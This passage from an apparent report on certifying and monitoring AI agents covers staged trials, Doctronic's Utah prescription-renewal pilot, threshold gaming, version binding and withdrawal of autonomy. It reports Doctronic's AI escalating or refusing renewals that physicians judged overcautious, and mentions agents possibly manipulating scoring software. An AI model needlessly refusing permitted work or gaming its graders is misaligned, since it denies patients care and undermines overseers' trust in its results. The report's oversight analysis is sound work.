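| 1. Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some impossible, with five runs of each | Accuracy, pass^k, refusal of impossible tasks, confidence calibration, cost | Stable pass^k and refusals above the service's threshold |
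| 2. Replay | Archived emergencies, with the images available at the time | Agreement with the maps analysts delivered, validity of the agent's evidence, speed | Within the service's usual quality tolerance |
| 3. Shadow mode | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful refusals, time saved | Good results across types of event |
| 4. Supervised use | Maps go through normal quality control | Rejections and effort spent on corrections | Few rejections over a set period |
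| 5. Conditional autonomy | Only sub-tasks where errors matter little | Continuous monitoring | Withdrawal on any drift |

Angelidis and colleagues left the thresholds blank on purpose, writing that the protocol "fixes the structure, not the numbers". They found that no agent had formally passed even the first stage, and that nobody had published a replay or shadow-mode study of a satellite-mapping agent.

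The order is sensible because an agent can fail the first three stages without hurting anyone. In replay, the analysts' maps may contain errors, and an agent that corrected them would score worse than one that repeated them. The archives are also public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. Shadow mode avoids the training-data problem but can't measure the catch rate, because nobody has to decide whether to act on the agent's output. A firm can measure the catch rate only from stage four onwards, where few rejections may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking the output.

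### What have shadow-mode and supervised trials found?

Shadow-mode trials, also called silent trials, are common in healthcare. *AI is already in the theatre of war*, an article on medical chatbots, describes a silent trial of PEACH, a chatbot that advises on care around the time of surgery. Clinicians made their own decisions first, then compared them with the chatbot's answers. Accuracy was high over 240 uses, and the team checked each deviation for potential harm. Even if none of the 240 answers had been harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1.2%. The team also updated the chatbot when it found problems, so the 240 uses don't all test the same version.

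*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial of a program that checks a live agent's output for plausible fabrications. On its first run, the checker raised a false alarm about star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker raised no alarms for the next 26 days. That record is decent evidence that the checker will rarely raise false alarms, but it doesn't show that the checker would detect a real fabrication. The checker did stop six attacks in offline tests, but that is too few to establish that it would.

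The two sanctions matches that Tuan and Sanyal's bank agent missed in shadow mode also had a simple cause, a rule that dropped accents from Vietnamese names. Shadow mode therefore seems good at finding recurring faults, but none of these three trials was big enough to show a low failure rate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in healthcare, reports that silent trials vary widely in their terms and reporting, and that no formal guidance exists for them.

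The best-documented case of supervised use is in Utah, where people have renewed prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic since January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals are issued, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone unless its own rules require a clinician.

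Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, which is the agreement rate the company quotes publicly.

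The 91% figure is the better guide. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The second physicians sided with the AI in about two-thirds of these cases, which suggests that the physicians had quite different standards. They might have disagreed just as often about the renewals that the first physician approved, had a second physician reviewed those.

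The Utah Department of Commerce set explicit limits for a second company, Legion Health, requiring more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the first limit. But a disagreement isn't necessarily a harmful failure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the disagreements reported in the early months carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". A sample of 250 requests is also too small to distinguish similar systems reliably. A system that physicians agree with 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of clearing the 98% limit.

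### Gaming

When a higher autonomy level is worth money, vendors and managers have a reason to get agents past the threshold by any means available. Fixing the threshold before the test helps, and the developers in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* also decided beforehand which days to exclude from their results. The number of attempts needs a limit too. If a vendor submits ten versions of an agent, each of which would pass 90% of scenarios in the long run, there is an 87% chance that at least one will reach 95% on a 30-scenario suite.

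Hidden tests stop developers from tuning an agent to the questions. Hsu and colleagues propose a shared test environment for comparisons between banks, with a secret set of scenarios that changes over time. Somebody also has to protect the answers, check that agents can't manipulate the scoring software, and investigate unusual successes. However, a shared environment differs from any one bank's own systems, so a good result there is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave at that bank.

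Independent assessors matter most where grading takes judgement. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the reviews in Utah, though the state has started an independent review. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform in his study, and one person wrote both the material behind the test scenarios and the checklist for judging their coverage. Tuan and Sanyal disclose this and report their unfavourable results, but a buyer should still want someone else to repeat the work. The assessor should also choose the scenarios, since an outsider who reruns the vendor's test will miss whatever that test leaves out.

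### When does a result expire?

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Tuan and Sanyal enforce this through version binding, which ties a certificate's digital signature to the agent's code, its model version and the formal description of the industry's rules. Changing any of these invalidates the certificate. A computer can check that the agent still matches its certificate before letting it run.

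Strict binding is easy to enforce, but it would make a firm repeat its tests after correcting a spelling mistake in the code. Hsu and colleagues instead sort changes into those that void a result, those that call for partial retesting and those that have no effect. The following would normally void it:

- a new model or new surrounding software that could alter the behaviour tested
- a new kind of work, or a new type of action with worse consequences
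- the removal of a critical safeguard
- new access rights
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other

If many agents run on one shared platform, a failure of the platform's own safeguards would invalidate all their results at once. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* also suggests that laboratories consider revalidating after changes to prompts or knowledge sources. These changes are easy to overlook because they can look like routine maintenance. In Utah, after physicians judged some of the refusals by Doctronic's system overcautious, one of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well improve the system, but the 91% agreement rate would then describe an older version.

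Version binding can't detect a change in the agent's surroundings. If fraudsters discover a new trick, the refund agent's software stays the same but the old test cases no longer represent its work. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a companion paper on monitoring after certification, recommends responding with a new certification or a revised description of where the system may operate. It reserves cuts in authority for changes in the system itself. This distinction seems too strict for the refund firm, which should reduce the agent's authority by bringing back its reviewers while it retests.

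Results also need an expiry date, because nobody will notice every change. Tuan and Sanyal require a maximum age for results but don't say what it should be. Hsu and colleagues suggest letting a result lapse after a fixed number of days unless the bank renews it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) runs for 12 months, which is a long time for a system whose developer may retune it.

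### When should a firm withdraw a level?

Eide and Holt describe a staged response for robots whose behaviour is worsening on several measures at once. The operator first narrows what the robot may do and re-evaluates it, then suspends it if the problem continues, and revokes its authorisation if only retraining or new hardware would fix it. A single bad reading doesn't count until someone confirms it, because sensors and graders can be wrong, but a collision or similar emergency triggers an immediate response. Eide and Holt have no data for setting the trigger values and invite operators to supply some.

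The refund firm can use its failure limit to decide how many wrong payments should trigger withdrawal of the agent's autonomy level. Suppose it audits 2,000 unreviewed refunds a month, at a cost of £1,000. An agent exactly at the 0.05% limit would average one wrong payment in that sample. If the firm withdrew the level after any wrong payment, it would wrongly do so in about 63% of months. If it withdrew the level only after four in a month, that would fall to 2%. With the higher trigger, it would withdraw the level from an agent with four times the permitted failure rate in 57% of months, and within three months about 92% of the time. A single wrong payment of £10,000 should still prompt immediate action.

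Withdrawing authority can itself cause harm. A robot that loses its authority halfway through lifting a patient shouldn't simply stop, so Eide and Holt have it reach a safe position and hand over to a person. Before it regains authority, they require a person to confirm each important action and then supervise a trial period, and an audit to find the cause of the failure. If authority could never be restored, operators would have a reason to hide problems. Every confirmed failure that led to recertification is added to the next test.

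In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose letting a hospital withhold or downgrade particular actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. Similarly, the refund firm might stop the agent from paying large claims when the fraud check is down, but let it keep paying small ones.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This was a good reason not to suspend the pilot at that stage, but it will no longer apply once those reviews end. News From The States reports that the state can modify or cancel the programme if it misses its safety benchmarks.

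### Delay or a false grant?

Eide and Holt argue that expanding an agent's authority should be harder than reducing it, because people can recover from a delay but not always from the harm of wrongly granting authority. That is a good default, but delay can also do harm. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and they don't show how many deaths AI renewals would prevent. The state's AI office had no robust evidence of benefits in the spring because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

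The comparison also depends on what happens without the agent. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue, with limited review of recent tests or changes in the patient's condition. A patient whom the AI turns away may therefore get only a cursory check. Physicians considered 31% of Doctronic's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Some of the others presumably needed a person, but each needless escalation has a downside that an agreement rate for approvals doesn't measure.

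A false refusal costs the refund firm about £5,000 a month in reviews of 10,000 refunds that didn't need them. A false grant to an agent with a 0.2% failure rate costs about £1,000 a month, from about 20 wrong payments of £50 each, and the firm would probably discover the mistake through its monthly audit within three months. On these figures, the firm loses more by waiting. This would change if the losses fell on customers, a single error could cost £100,000, or the firm had no audit and the false grant could continue for years.
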